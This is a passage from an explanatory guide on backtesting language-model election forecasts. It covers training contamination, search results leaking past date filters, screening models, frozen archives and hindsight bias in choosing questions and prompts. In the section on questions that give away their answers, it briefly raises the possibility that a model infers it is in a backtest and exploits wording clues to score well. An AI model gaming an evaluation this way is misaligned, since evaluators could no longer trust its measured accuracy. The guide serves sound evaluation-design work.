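| 20% | 0.64 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Knowing the result barely improves a forecast for a safe seat but can greatly improve one for an upset. Suppose that 27 of 35 Senate races are safe at 97 percent and eight are toss-ups at 50 percent. If the favorites win the safe seats, a forecaster using those probabilities has an average Brier score of about 0.058, where lower is better. A model that partly remembers the eight close races, and so gives each winner 75 percent, averages about 0.015. Leakage in fewer than a quarter of the races has cut the score by nearly three quarters. The average contamination rate is therefore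 a poor guide to how much leakage affects the score, and a tester with limited time should check the close races first.

The formula is an assumption, and Zhang and Stadie tested it by contaminating a model on purpose. They trained two copies of an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B, on the same 95 million additional tokens. This text included news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The documents gave the outcomes in one copy's training text, and the researchers removed the outcomes from the other's. They varied the number of documents per question from zero to 64. With no documents, the two copies did equally well. One document improved the Brier score by about 0.01, sixteen by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063.

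As the formula predicts, the gain was concentrated on the questions that the clean copy got most wrong. At 64 documents it was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions and 0.010 on the easiest. The formula's prediction was within the margin of error in seven of ten comparisons. Its largest miss was on the hardest questions, where the leaked text moved the forecasts much less than elsewhere (*w* was about 0.16 instead of 0.5), so for a big upset the formula gives something closer to an upper limit than an estimate. The fitted weights for the whole set rose from about 0.24 with one document to 0.42 with 64, which suggests that partial memory is realistic. The experiment covers only one model, and only extra training of an existing model, so the weights for a frontier model could be quite different.

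The formula also doesn't account for misleading leaks. A model's training data might include a story about a candidate's lead on election night but not the later count that reversed it. Such cases would make a contaminated model look worse than an uncontaminated one.

### Two ways to estimate the inflation

Because the scores can't reveal the inflation by themselves, the tester needs a reference from outside the backtest. Zhang and Stadie offer two estimators.

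The first method checks whether the Brier score suddenly worsens at the training cutoff. A model's legitimate knowledge fades gradually as events get further past the cutoff, but its memory of results stops abruptly there because the training data contains no later results. The size of that change therefore measures how much memory inflated the model's apparent accuracy on questions that settled just before the cutoff. Economists use the same idea, called regression discontinuity, to study rules that change at a sharp threshold.

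The jump can be too small to detect. If polls before the cutoff had already made an election nearly certain, the model can forecast it accurately without having seen the result, so training on the result improves the forecast little. Results from the last days before the cutoff may also have had little time to reach the training data.

The jump can also be too large. In the experiment with the two copies, 83 percent of the planted outcomes were "no", and the contaminated copy became more likely to answer "no" to any question. This hurt its scores on questions after the cutoff, so the jump was 0.052 when the true inflation was about 0.024. Something similar could happen with elections. A model trained on reports of the Republican victories of 2024 might lean Republican in 2026, when Democrats won the Senate, and its poor score in 2026 would look like evidence that it had memorized 2024.

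The second estimator compares the model with an older one that cannot have seen any of the results. Economists call this difference-in-differences. For the 2024 Senate races, the older model could be an open-weight model released before November 2024, and the model under test could be Fable 5.1, whose training data includes the 2024 results but not those of 2026. With invented scores:

| Average Brier score | 2024 races | 2026 races |
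|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Fable 5.1's advantage | 0.07 | 0.02 |

In 2026 neither model could have memorized the results, so the advantage of 0.02 reflects skill and fresher knowledge. In 2024 the advantage is 0.07, and the extra 0.05 is the estimated inflation from memorization. Adding it to Fable 5.1's 2024 score gives a corrected score of 0.10.

The older model can be less accurate than the newer one, because a constant difference in skill cancels out. But its accuracy has to change between the two sets of questions by as much as the newer model's would if that model had not been trained on the results. A very weak model fails this requirement because it has so little useful knowledge that recency hardly affects its accuracy. Zhang and Stadie estimated the inflation for Qwen3.5-35B at 0.020 using GPT-5 as the comparison, and at 0.055 using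 GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose data ends in September 2021. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, but a poor choice of comparison model nearly tripled the estimate.

Using GPT-5 as the comparison, the researchers found no significant leakage in five models whose raw scores had looked suspicious, but their tests could only detect score inflation above roughly 0.05 to 0.10. The final forecasts from FiftyPlusOne and Polymarket for control of the Senate differed by 0.02 in Brier score, so the tests could miss a leak several times larger than the difference between two good forecasters.

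They did find one clear signal, which they describe as "a contamination footprint, not an accusation". ForecastBench had kept forecasts that GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1 made before the questions settled, so these cannot contain a leak. GPT-5.5's advantage over them was 0.078 larger on questions from the 90 days before its December 2025 cutoff than on questions from the 90 days after. The size of this difference is uncertain because the estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and the same calculation at dates without a cutoff gave jumps of up to 0.048.

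This design can also reuse sealed live forecasts. If a tester seals forecasts of the midterms in October 2026, they will still be free of leakage in 2028, when every new model will have been trained on the results. A later tester can use them to score the older model without having to run it, which helps because the developer may have withdrawn it.

### Hundreds of races on one night

The jump estimator works best when questions settle on many different dates. The 2026 midterms decided 435 House races and 35 Senate races on nearly the same date. Suppose a model's training data ends in March 2027. All 470 races were decided about four months before that cutoff. To measure a jump, the tester needs results from shortly before and shortly after the cutoff, and the only elections then are a few special and local ones.

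Adding other kinds of questions would fill the gap around March, but the jump would then measure how well the model remembered things like February's interest-rate decisions. To draw any conclusion about November, the tester would have to assume how accuracy without remembered results changes over the months in between. Zhang and Stadie call this an extra assumption, and their data on programming problems did not support it.

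A cutoff in election week wouldn't help much, because nearly all the races would fall on one side of it and the training data would contain only the first few days of reporting. Primaries are more useful. States hold them on different dates from March to September, so a model with a June 2026 cutoff has primary results before and after it. But only a few states vote on each date, and primaries depend on different things from general elections.

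The margin of error is harder to estimate. Forecasts for questions that settle in the same month tend to be right or wrong together, so Zhang and Stadie treat all questions from one source in one month as a single group when they calculate uncertainty. The 470 midterm races from Polymarket therefore count as one group. The usual method estimates uncertainty by drawing groups at random many times and measuring how much the result varies. With only one group, every draw returns the same 470 races, so the result never varies and the method can't estimate the uncertainty.

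Most of the evidence therefore has to come from comparing the model with an older one. Because the two can be compared race by race, a polling error that affected both forecasts partly cancels out. But the comparison also needs a second set of races whose results were in neither model's training data, and for general elections that means comparing a handful of election nights.

Differences in partisan lean can also distort this comparison. Suppose the older model leans slightly more Democratic than the newer one, and neither has memorized any results. The lean hurts the older model in 2024, when Trump won all seven swing states, but helps it in 2026, when Democrats did better than the polls suggested. The newer model's advantage is then larger in 2024 than in 2026, which is the same pattern a leak would produce. A tester can check for this by also comparing the models on an election where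 the lean would have the opposite effect from 2024, such as 2022, if both models' training data ends before it. Another option is to measure each model's average partisan error and correct for it.

Zhang and Stadie recommend using several comparison models, since disagreement among them shows how much the estimate depends on which model is chosen. The tester can also give all the models the same saved polls and news from before the as-of date, so that the newer model's more recent training data matters less. Both precautions take little effort, but a few election nights are still a small sample, so it is better to report the estimated inflation as a range than to subtract it from a score as though it were exact.

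### Models trained only on older text

The cleanest way to avoid training contamination is to train a model only on text from before the election, as several research groups have done. *TiMaGPT*, which *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes as its closest predecessor, is a series of twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a series of twelve larger models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024.

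Yan and colleagues sorted web pages by the date a crawler collected them. A page collected in 2016 may date from the 1990s, but it cannot contain news from 2017. They also had to teach the models to follow instructions, and the usual training examples, written by people or newer models, can contain later knowledge. They therefore had a newer model write questions and answers from each year's own pages, using only words from the source page and a list of connecting words. The resulting models seem to lack later knowledge. When asked about Claude Code, a programming tool from 2025, the 2024 model invented a wrong answer.

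Training text is hard to date accurately. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English text from before 1931. An early version answered that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws, although Roosevelt first won the presidency in November 1932. The final version still has some knowledge of the Second World War and the United Nations. The team had filtered the data for anachronisms, but modern documents with wrong dates and old books with modern introductions or footnotes can slip through. A backtest of the 1932 election on this model would have the same problem as one on a current model, because the training data may include the result.

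These models also perform worse than models with no date limit. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, ten times as much text as each DatedGPT model. They write that users give up "very little" performance. But on seven tests of common sense and general knowledge, their largest model averaged 58.1 percent, against 69.2 percent for Gemma 3 4B, a model of the same size with no date limit. On one set of easy science questions, the scores were 54.4 and 81.8 percent. As the researchers argue, much of the loss comes from the smaller scale of training and could shrink with more text and computing power. Still, eleven points is a large gap, and Gemma 3 4B is far weaker than the models people ask about elections.

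The loss is larger for models whose training data ends in the distant past. Talkie does worse than a model of the same design trained on the modern web with the same amount of computing, and half the difference remains after removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930. On *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, the talkie models score 20 to 23 for knowledge, compared with 94 for Kimi K3 and 98 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

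The annual training cutoffs are also a drawback for testing election forecasts. Kelly and colleagues released one model for the end of each year, and US national elections are in November. The training data for the end-of-2024 model includes that year's election result, so the tester has to use the end-of-2023 model, which has no data from the last ten months of the campaign. The tester could give each model the polls available at the time of the forecast to make up for the missing months. The series does include a model trained before the result for each of the six national elections from 2014 to 2024, which no frontier model can offer.

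A good score for the 2023 model on the 2024 election is no evidence that a frontier model such as GPT-6 Astra would have forecast it well. Zhang and Stadie argue more generally that a model old enough to predate the outcome of every question is too outdated to stand in for the one being tested. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) introduces another series of dated models and proposes the more modest use of comparing them with undated models of similar size to estimate how much later knowledge inflates a result.

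Yan and colleagues did this within their own series of models, using 61,290 news headlines about companies. They had each model judge whether a headline was good or bad for the share price, and measured how well the answers predicted the next day's returns. When the model for the previous year judged each headline, a typical difference in its answers corresponded to a difference of 0.28 percentage points in the next day's return. When the 2024 model judged all the headlines, including those from years it had already read about, the figure rose to 0.33. Some of that rise may come from more up-to-date knowledge rather than leakage, because the 2024 model had also read more of the news published before each headline.

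An election version would have the same problem. The 2023 and 2024 models differ by both the election result and ten months of campaign news. Separating their effects would require a pair of models with cutoffs just before and just after election day, which the yearly series do not include.

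## When search returns the result

A model with web search can look up who won an election even if it learned nothing about the election in training. For example, a tester might backtest forecasts of Ohio's 2024 Senate race, in which the Republican Bernie Moreno beat the Democratic incumbent, Sherrod Brown. If the as-of date is October 1, 2024, the tester wants the model to search the web as a forecaster could have done that day. The usual precaution is to limit the search to older pages. Google's "before:" operator and DuckDuckGo's date range are meant to do this, but both let a lot of later information through.

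### How later information gets past a date filter

A search engine attaches one date to each web address, but the page's owner can change the text at any time. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched for material from before November 2021 on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. One result was a missile database that first appeared in 2017, but its editors had kept adding launches through 2023. In the Ohio case, Moreno's Wikipedia biography existed well before October 2024, so it can pass a date filter, but its first line now contains the word "senator". Lists of polls have the same problem, because editors often add the election result as an extra row after the count.

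Newer material can also appear beside an old article whose text hasn't changed. For the same missile question, El Lahib and colleagues found a 2016 article with a "related articles" box that included a launch from December 2023. A September 2024 article about the Ohio race could have a similar box with a headline about Brown's 2026 Senate campaign. Even without mentioning 2024, the headline would reveal that Brown lost that year, because he wouldn't be trying to return to the Senate if he had kept his seat.

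Some page dates are wrong. Paleka and colleagues limited a Google search to January through September 2024 and got a page dated January 14 that highlighted a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. A tester could also check the date printed on the page, but that can be wrong too. El Lahib and colleagues found a page marked "last updated" in 2020 that discussed Finland joining NATO in 2023. In an election backtest, a county's results page could still show the date staff set up its template that spring.

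A search result can also reveal the answer by what it leaves out. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict that runs to 2025 and includes no war. Similarly, if a table of Wisconsin's senators has the heading "1848 to 2025" and no new name after 2013, a model can infer that Tammy Baldwin won re-election in 2024, even though only the heading is newer than the as-of date.

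Search rankings can leak later information even when every page predates the cutoff, because Google orders old pages with its current algorithm. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with a date limit of 2020. One of the top results was an article on how the Electoral College works, although few people connected that date with US politics until the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently returned pages about the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Outsiders can't confirm the cause, but the most plausible explanation is that these pages ranked higher because their topics later became important.

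Forecasts of Ohio's March 2024 Republican Senate primary, in which Moreno beat Frank LaRose and Matt Dolan, could have the same problem. A search of January 2024 articles may put Moreno's coverage first because he is now a senator, and a model that treats coverage as a sign of support would raise its estimate of his chances. Screening the pages can't fix this, since every article really was published before the primary. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking articles by simple word counts or with an older model, though this makes the search results worse.

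### How much gets through

El Lahib and colleagues measured this leakage on 393 settled Metaculus questions. They had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries per question, then collected about 100 pages per question from Google, with the search limited to dates before the question opened. They repeated this on DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 questions. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, read each page together with the question and its answer, and rated the leakage from 0 (none that matters) to 4 (the page gives the answer).

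On Google, 71 percent of the questions had at least one page with strong leakage (a rating of 3 or 4), and 41 percent had at least one page that gave the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81 and 55 percent. About a third of all pages contained information from after the cutoff. To check the model's ratings, two people rated 134 of the pages, and the model matched them exactly on 76 percent.

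These percentages partly depend on how many pages the researchers collected, since one leaking page in a hundred is enough for a question to count. A model that reads four pages would see the answer less often, unless it searches for the outcome directly.

They then measured the effect on forecasts, using 93 yes/no questions from 2025, after the training cutoff of gpt-oss-120b. For each question, the Google search had returned at least one page with the answer. The model forecast each question several times with different sets of pages:

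| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Only pages with strong leakage or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Only pages that give the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The leaks made a forecaster that was hardly better than a constant 50 percent look good. But 0.108 is not the score to expect from an ordinary backtest with a date filter. The researchers picked questions for which the answer was available and gave the model only the leaky pages, while a real search would mix those few pages with dozens of others. The same model also rated the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages the same way both times.

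Leakage was more common for older questions. For questions with cutoffs in 2021 and 2022, about 46 percent of the pages Google returned contained information from after the cutoff, compared with 27 percent for 2025. Editors have had less time to update pages about recent events. Elections may be an exception, since editors rewrite winning candidates' pages within hours.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar leak by dating the claims in a model's explanation. On the 827 questions that settled after all three models' training cutoffs, date-filtered search raised the weight of later claims from almost nothing to between 16.7 and 18.5 percent. The models could not have learned these facts in training, so nearly all of the increase must have come from the search results.

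### Screening pages with a second model

Many testers add a second language model that reads each search result and removes anything from after the as-of date. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) used four safeguards: the search engine's date filter, a screening model, date limits on data tools such as share prices, and a block on the pages that would settle each question. A different model then audited 2,272 search results. According to this audit, the screening model caught 320 of 341 leaks (94 percent) but also removed 30 percent of the clean results.

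Only 1.5 percent of the results that reached the forecaster contained a leak, but they affected 14 of the 76 questions that used web search (18 percent). One leaked result can give away the answer to a question, so a tester should report the share of questions affected as well as the share of results. The true figures could be higher or lower, because language models made both judgments. In one case, the screening model wrongly removed a page about the usual June weather in Dijon because it mentioned June 2025.

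The screening model's instructions also matter. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026), Chai, Zheng and colleagues gave five models 61 past questions with unrestricted web access, then added a screening model. The models' scores fell by 25 to 37 points on a 100-point scale. Without screening, GPT-5.4 gave Apple's exact highest share price on January 23, 2026, $249.41, in all three runs. With screening, it missed by $1.49 to $2.99. The unscreened models had no date filter, so the drop is larger than leaks through a date filter would explain.

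This screening model is given the question and the correct answer, and removes any page that reveals the answer. Wang and colleagues object that it can also remove a legitimate forecast for being right, as it did with one that predicted an award nomination two days before the announcement. In the Ohio backtest, it could remove an October column that correctly predicted a Moreno win and keep one that predicted a Brown win, which would make the forecasting model look worse than it is.

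Paleka and colleagues describe a bias in the opposite direction. Suppose an October 2024 article argued that Brown would keep his seat, and an editor later added a note that Moreno had won. Screening removes the whole article, including the mistaken argument that a forecaster would have read at the time. If editors add such notes more often to articles that turned out wrong, the remaining articles favor the eventual winner, and the model looks more accurate than it is.

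Wang and colleagues show the screening model only the page and the as-of date, without the question or the answer, to reduce the risk that screening favors one side. The model removes sidebars and advertisements, then withholds the whole page if what remains contains information from after the as-of date or if its timing is unclear. They also hide the search engine's titles and previews, because the engine writes them at the time of the search rather than on the as-of date.

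The screening model withheld 16 percent of about 300,000 pages. When the researchers had it review 3,087 pages again with more reasoning, it found later information in only 14 that it had passed the first time. Screening for the whole study cost about $1,200, so a tester with a few dozen races can easily afford it. But it doesn't remove the bias that Paleka and colleagues describe, because it still withholds articles with later notes.

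### Frozen archives

It is safer to search only pages saved before the as-of date. A copy saved on September 30, 2024 cannot contain the November result, even if the owner later updated the live page. Wang and colleagues built such an archive for July 1, 2026 from about 20 million English news pages that the nonprofit Common Crawl had collected and 684 Wikipedia articles, each in its last version before that date. Their search ranks pages by matching words, using word frequencies from the archive alone, so later events cannot affect the order. They point out that an earlier benchmark, BTF-2, also saves its pages in advance but takes their order from a live Google search.

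A tester can also use a frozen archive to check other methods. Wang and colleagues ran eight models with the archive alone, with screened web search alone, and with both. The archive alone gave about four fifths of the improvement from using both. Since the archive cannot leak, most of the benefit of search in their tests must be real.

However, the archive contains only English-language pages and lacks many from companies, regulators and government agencies. On the 33 politics questions, it raised the average score by only 0.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.5 for screened web search, although with so few questions the difference could be due to chance. An archive for an election test would need sources beyond general news, such as polling reports and local coverage.

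A tester can use the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages, to collect particular pages in advance, such as a pollster's release. *TimeWarp* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents, gives two reasons against letting agents browse it directly: they get errors when they try to open pages it never saved, and it limits how fast anyone can send requests.

### Checking the date of every claim

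A tester can check what the model writes instead of checking the pages. Zhang and colleagues built TimeSPEC to do this. The model first searches with a date filter and drafts a forecast with its reasons. A supervising model splits the reasons into single claims and looks up when each one became public. If any claim is too recent, the system searches again, writes a new draft and checks that too. The final forecast uses only the question and the approved claims.

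On the 827 questions described above, TimeSPEC cut the weight of leaked claims from 17–18 percent to 3–4 percent. On 1,942 older questions, whose results the models might also have learned in training, it cut that weight from 13.1 to 1.8 percent for Qwen3.5-35B and from 4.7 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Accuracy, measured as 100 percent minus the average Brier score, fell by 1.5 and 0.3 points, respectively.

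The researchers interpret lost accuracy as a measure of how much the leak had helped. Their best evidence is a test of ranking stocks from December 2019, just before the pandemic. With ordinary date-filtered search, leaked claims accounted for 73 percent of the weight. TimeSPEC cut that to 12 percent, and the ranking score fell from 0.72 to 0.61. For US Supreme Court cases, where older precedent matters most, the score barely changed. But some of the loss could come from removing legitimate claims. TimeSPEC treats a claim about "2023" as public only from December 31 of that year, so a backtest as of October 1, 2024 would discard "Brown outraised Moreno in 2024" even if it came from a July report.

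Checking claims also doesn't catch every leak. Each claim about Moreno's strong start in the primary could be correctly dated, but the search ranking would still have determined which claims the model saw. The final step also relies on telling the model to use only the approved claims, and the same model still has whatever it learned in training.

### Hindcast: a worked example

Hindcast, which Ye and colleagues released in July 2026, shows how to build a frozen archive and how the choice of questions can undo some of the archive's benefit. The archive contains posts and comments from 20 Reddit forums between January 2024 and January 2026. The researchers removed deleted content, very short texts and anything with a vote score below 5, which left 220,943 posts and about 18.1 million comments.

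Every document has an exact creation time. When a model searches the archive or opens a post, a comment thread or an author's history, the database returns only documents created before the as-of date. The check is part of the database query, so the model cannot bypass it by rewording its request. As a second safeguard, searches skip the months after the as-of date.

Two smaller risks remain, one from vote counts and one from ranking. The researchers say the archive captured posts when people wrote them, but the vote counts must date from later. Some of the votes that got a post into the archive may therefore have come after the as-of date, perhaps because the post turned out to be right. Hindcast also ranks posts with a language model from 2025. That matters little for Hindcast's own tests, since most have an as-of date of January 31, 2026, the archive's last day, but in a backtest of the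 2024 election the ranking could favor posts about people who became important later, as in the "wuhan" search.

The researchers took their questions from settled Polymarket markets, which also provide a market price from the same date for comparison. They tested nine open-weight models on 216 markets, with and without the archive, running each five times. Searching the archive lowered the average Brier score of eight of the nine. Qwen3-32B had the largest percentage improvement, with its score falling 23 percent, from 0.234 to 0.179. The ninth model, which has 7 billion parameters and writes long chains of reasoning, got worse, from 0.256 to 0.318.

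This result is hard to interpret because of how the researchers chose the 216 markets. They started with 3,427 markets that had settled as yes or no. For each one, a language model searched the archive up to the market's closing date and judged how strongly the posts supported the side that had won. The researchers kept only markets with strong support, reasoning that a market Reddit never discussed cannot test a search tool. But this rule also removes markets that Reddit discussed at length and got wrong. Wang and colleagues likewise criticize the set for favoring questions the archive already answers.

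The effect can be large. Suppose Reddit users discuss ten close Senate races, favoring the eventual winner in eight and the loser in two. A model that always gives Reddit's favorite an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 on each of the eight and 0.64 on each of the two, for an average Brier score of 0.16. If the selection rule drops the two races Reddit got wrong, the same model scores 0.04. Comparing two models on the remaining races may still be informative, but comparing one model with and without search is not, because the rule has kept only races in which Reddit favored the winner.

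Even with this advantage, the archive hurt forecasts on some topics. Across eight models, the researchers counted the wrong answers that the archive turned right and subtracted the right answers that it turned wrong. The result was +16 for sports, +12 for awards, −7 for elections and politics, and −31 for entertainment. They blame speculation, which models took as evidence. The politics figure is small and could be due to chance, but Hindcast provides no evidence that Reddit helps with elections. Selecting markets by the amount of discussion, whichever side it favored, would make the test fairer.

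### A checklist for a dated election archive

A tester replaying an election needs less text than Hindcast has, but more kinds of data. The archive for the 2026 midterms is easiest to build from copies saved during the campaign. For earlier elections, the tester has to reconstruct an archive from dated captures.

- Save each poll as the pollster first published it, with the release date as well as the interview dates, and store any correction as a separate entry with its own date.
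- Recompute polling averages from the saved polls. A site that smooths its average can change September's value after October's polls come out, so a chart downloaded today may not match what readers saw.
- Use pollster quality scores from before the election. A score from 2025 already reflects how accurate the pollster was in 2024.
- Record the race handicappers' ratings as they stood, with the date of every change. A final table of ratings shows only where each race ended up.
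- Store market prices with the time to the minute and the time zone, along with the contract's settlement rule. Keep them separate from the news, so that the tester can decide whether the model sees them. Wang and colleagues blocked 14 prediction-market sites for this reason.
- Use economic figures and fundraising totals as first released. Murphy warns that cutting a data series off at the as-of date is not enough when its publisher has revised the earlier values.
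- For news and reference pages, go by the date someone captured the page, not the date printed on it. For Wikipedia, take the last version before the as-of date.
- Collect the same material for every candidate, including those who lost or dropped out. If the winners have longer files, the archive itself gives away the result.
- Rank search results using only the archive, and check the date of every document each time the search returns it.
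- Before running the test, plant a few made-up documents dated the day after the as-of date and search for them by name. If any comes back, the date check has failed.

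## When questions and methods are chosen after the result

Hindsight selection can bias a backtest even when the training data and archive are free of leaks. The tester knows who won, and that knowledge can influence which questions the model gets, how they are worded, and which of several methods the tester reports.

### Questions that give away their answers

In 2021, a forecaster could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. If a backtest run in 2025 includes that question, the answer must be "no", because testers only use questions whose answers they know and she would not have turned 100 until April 2026. A model that knows the date of the test can work this out without knowing anything about her health. Paleka and colleagues, who give this example, call the problem logical leakage.

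The leak comes from keeping only questions that have settled. One benchmark, built from questions that settled between June 2023 and January 2024, includes a question on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. If there had been no war, the question would still be open, so its presence in the benchmark implies a "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of that benchmark's questions had settled early in this way. In a second benchmark, at least 10 percent were trivial for anyone who knew that they had settled by August 2024. An election example would be "Will Britain hold a general election before 2029?" The law doesn't require one until August 2029, so the answer could be no, but only a "yes" could be settled by 2027.

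Questions that testers write afterward from news reports can also give away their answers, because news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this in October, so the detail suggests that the answer is "yes".

To measure how much such clues reveal, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the dataset's earlier questions and tested it on later ones without giving it any news. It got over 80 percent of the yes/no questions right, and up to 80 percent of those with four options, where guessing would get 25 percent. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting site, it scored only 55 and 59 percent. A 2021 model can't have contained information about the events of 2024, so it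 must have learned patterns in how the questions were written.

It is unclear how much this has inflated published scores. DeBERTa was trained on similar questions, which may not be true of an ordinary chatbot. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that forecasting models exploited the clues. But a model can often infer that it is in a backtest, for example from a date in its system prompt.

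### Nominees, runoffs and missing races

Names are the most common clue in election questions. With an as-of date of June 1, 2024, the question "Will Kamala Harris beat Donald Trump?" reveals that Joe Biden will not be the Democratic nominee, seven weeks before he withdrew. With an as-of date of October 1, 2022, the word "runoff" in "Will Raphael Warnock win Georgia's Senate runoff?" reveals that no candidate will win a majority in November, and so the race will be close.

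The same applies to the background that researchers give simulated voters. The *FlockVote* prompt names Harris as the nominee and summarizes her policies, although its main model dates from April 2024. That is legitimate in a forecast made in September, but nobody could have made the same forecast in April. The model's age rules out only training contamination. Models may also fail to use news supplied in the prompt. In *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I* (2024), the prompt named Harris as Trump's opponent, yet the model still gave some probability to a vote for Biden in some groups, such as Catholics.

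Choosing "close races" after the votes are counted leaks information in a similar way. In New Jersey's 2021 election for governor, polls showed the Democrat, Phil Murphy, comfortably ahead, but he won by only about three points. Including New Jersey in a list of that year's close races reveals that the polls overstated his lead. Such a list also rewards uninformative forecasts. If it includes only races decided by less than two points, predicting an exact tie in every race gives errors of less than two points, which are smaller than the usual errors of polling averages.

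Some published lists of swing states may have been chosen with hindsight. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science*, tested their simulated voters on the 2020 election in 21 states, 11 of which they describe as swing or tipping-point states. A tipping-point state gives the winner the decisive electoral vote, so nobody can be sure which state it is until the votes are counted. Their references include a Wikipedia page on swing states that they accessed in October 2024. If they took their list from that page, they chose it before the 2024 election, which they also simulated, but four years after the 2020 election.

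A question list built from election results can also leave out races. In Florida, a candidate without an opponent wins without appearing on the ballot, so a list built from vote counts omits the seat. These seats are usually easy to forecast, so omitting them makes a model's average score look worse than that of a rival scored on every seat. Such a list also omits candidates who withdrew. Whether Biden would win re-election was an obvious question in March 2024, but a tester working from the November ballot would never ask it, and a model that gave Biden a high chance would escape a bad score.

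### Methods tuned until they match

Simulated voters are especially easy to adjust to a known result, because the researcher chooses the model, the wording, the details in each voter's profile and the description of each candidate. FlockVote used the 2020 election to help decide which details to include. Without education in the profiles, the simulation had Trump winning Wisconsin, which he lost. FlockVote kept education because it corrected the winner, but it also moved the Republican share further from the actual result in California, Georgia and Michigan. In Georgia, the share fell from 45.4 to 41.9 percent, while Trump actually won 49.9 percent of the two-party vote. Education seems to have made the simulated voters more Democratic in general, which happened to help in Wisconsin.

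Their choice of model mattered even more. Given the same neutral prompt about Georgia in 2024, four of six models put Harris ahead. One of the four, a newer version of the Qwen-Max model used for the main result, put her ahead by 16 points. The researchers call their choice of the older version "fortuitous" and say it was critical to their success. They also say they wanted to avoid the political biases of American models, which is a sensible reason, but a reader can't tell whether they chose that version before seeing the other models' results.

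Kang (2026), in *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation*, changed the description of an election instead. In a simulation of South Korea's 2017 presidential election, the centrist Ahn Cheol-soo got 0.9 percent of the vote, but he had actually won 21.4 percent. Kang rewrote the scenario to list Ahn first, describe his pledges in more detail and present the election as a three-way race. Ahn's share rose to 18.8 percent, and the average error across candidates fell from 13.3 to 5.1 points. All the information in the new version was public before the vote, and polls at the time showed a three-way race. But Kang already knew which candidate the simulation had underestimated. The experiment is good evidence that framing affects simulated voters, which was its purpose, but the 5.1-point error is weak evidence of how well the method would forecast a new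 election.

Comparisons between studies can be unfair for the same reason. *ElectionSim*, published in October 2024, forecast that Harris would win 8 of 15 battleground states. *GA-S³*, published seven months after the vote, compares its own electoral vote count with a forecast that has the same 8-of-15 split. Even if its researchers tuned nothing, they could have revised their method after the result, which the earlier forecasters could not do.

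### Turnout that nobody knew yet

Simulations usually need a correction for turnout, because many real people don't vote. Kang weighted each simulated voter by the turnout that South Korea's election commission had recorded for that voter's age group. If group *g* makes up a fraction *n* of the electorate, has turnout *t*, and gives a party a share *s* of its votes, the party's total share is

sum of (*n* × *t* × *s*) over all groups ÷ sum of (*n* × *t*) over all groups.

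Suppose half of an electorate is under 50, and Democrats win 60 percent of the younger voters and 45 percent of the older ones. If everyone votes, Democrats get 52.5 percent. If turnout is 45 percent among the young and 75 percent among the old, they get 50.6 percent. A forecaster who expected 60 percent turnout among the young and the same 75 percent among the old would have predicted 51.7 percent. Using recorded turnout therefore gives a forecast information about election day that could decide a close race.

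The weights helped only slightly in Kang's tests. They reduced the error in five of eight runs (six according to the paper's text), never by more than 0.8 points, and never changed the predicted winner. Still, a backtest should use the turnout from the previous comparable election, or an estimate published before the vote.

Another option is to have the language model estimate each person's chance of voting, as Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) did for the 2021 Czech parliamentary election in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*. This avoids using the recorded figures, but the estimates can be poor. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, gave 61 percent of the people no chance of voting, although about 65 percent of the electorate voted.

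### Twenty prompts and one election

A tester who tries enough methods can find one that looks impressive by chance. Suppose a tester writes 20 worthless prompts, and each guesses the winners of the seven 2024 swing states by the equivalent of a coin toss per state. Each prompt has a probability of (1/2)⁷ = 1/128 of getting all seven right, and 8/128 of getting at least six. The probability that at least one of the 20 prompts gets six or more is 1 − (1 − 8/128)²⁰, or 72 percent.

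| Result | Chance for one prompt | Chance that the best of 20 does this well |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 of 7 states | 23% | 99% |
| At least 6 of 7 states | 6% | 72% |
| All 7 states | 1% | 15% |

If the tester reports only the best prompt, readers will probably see a method that got at least six of the seven states right.

A perfect score is even easier to find among real prompts, because swing states tend to move together. A prompt that makes the model lean Republican may lead it to predict that Trump wins all seven. If half of the 20 prompts do this and the other half lean Democratic, ten get a perfect score on 2024. On the 2020 election, when Biden won six of the same states, those ten prompts would get only one state right.

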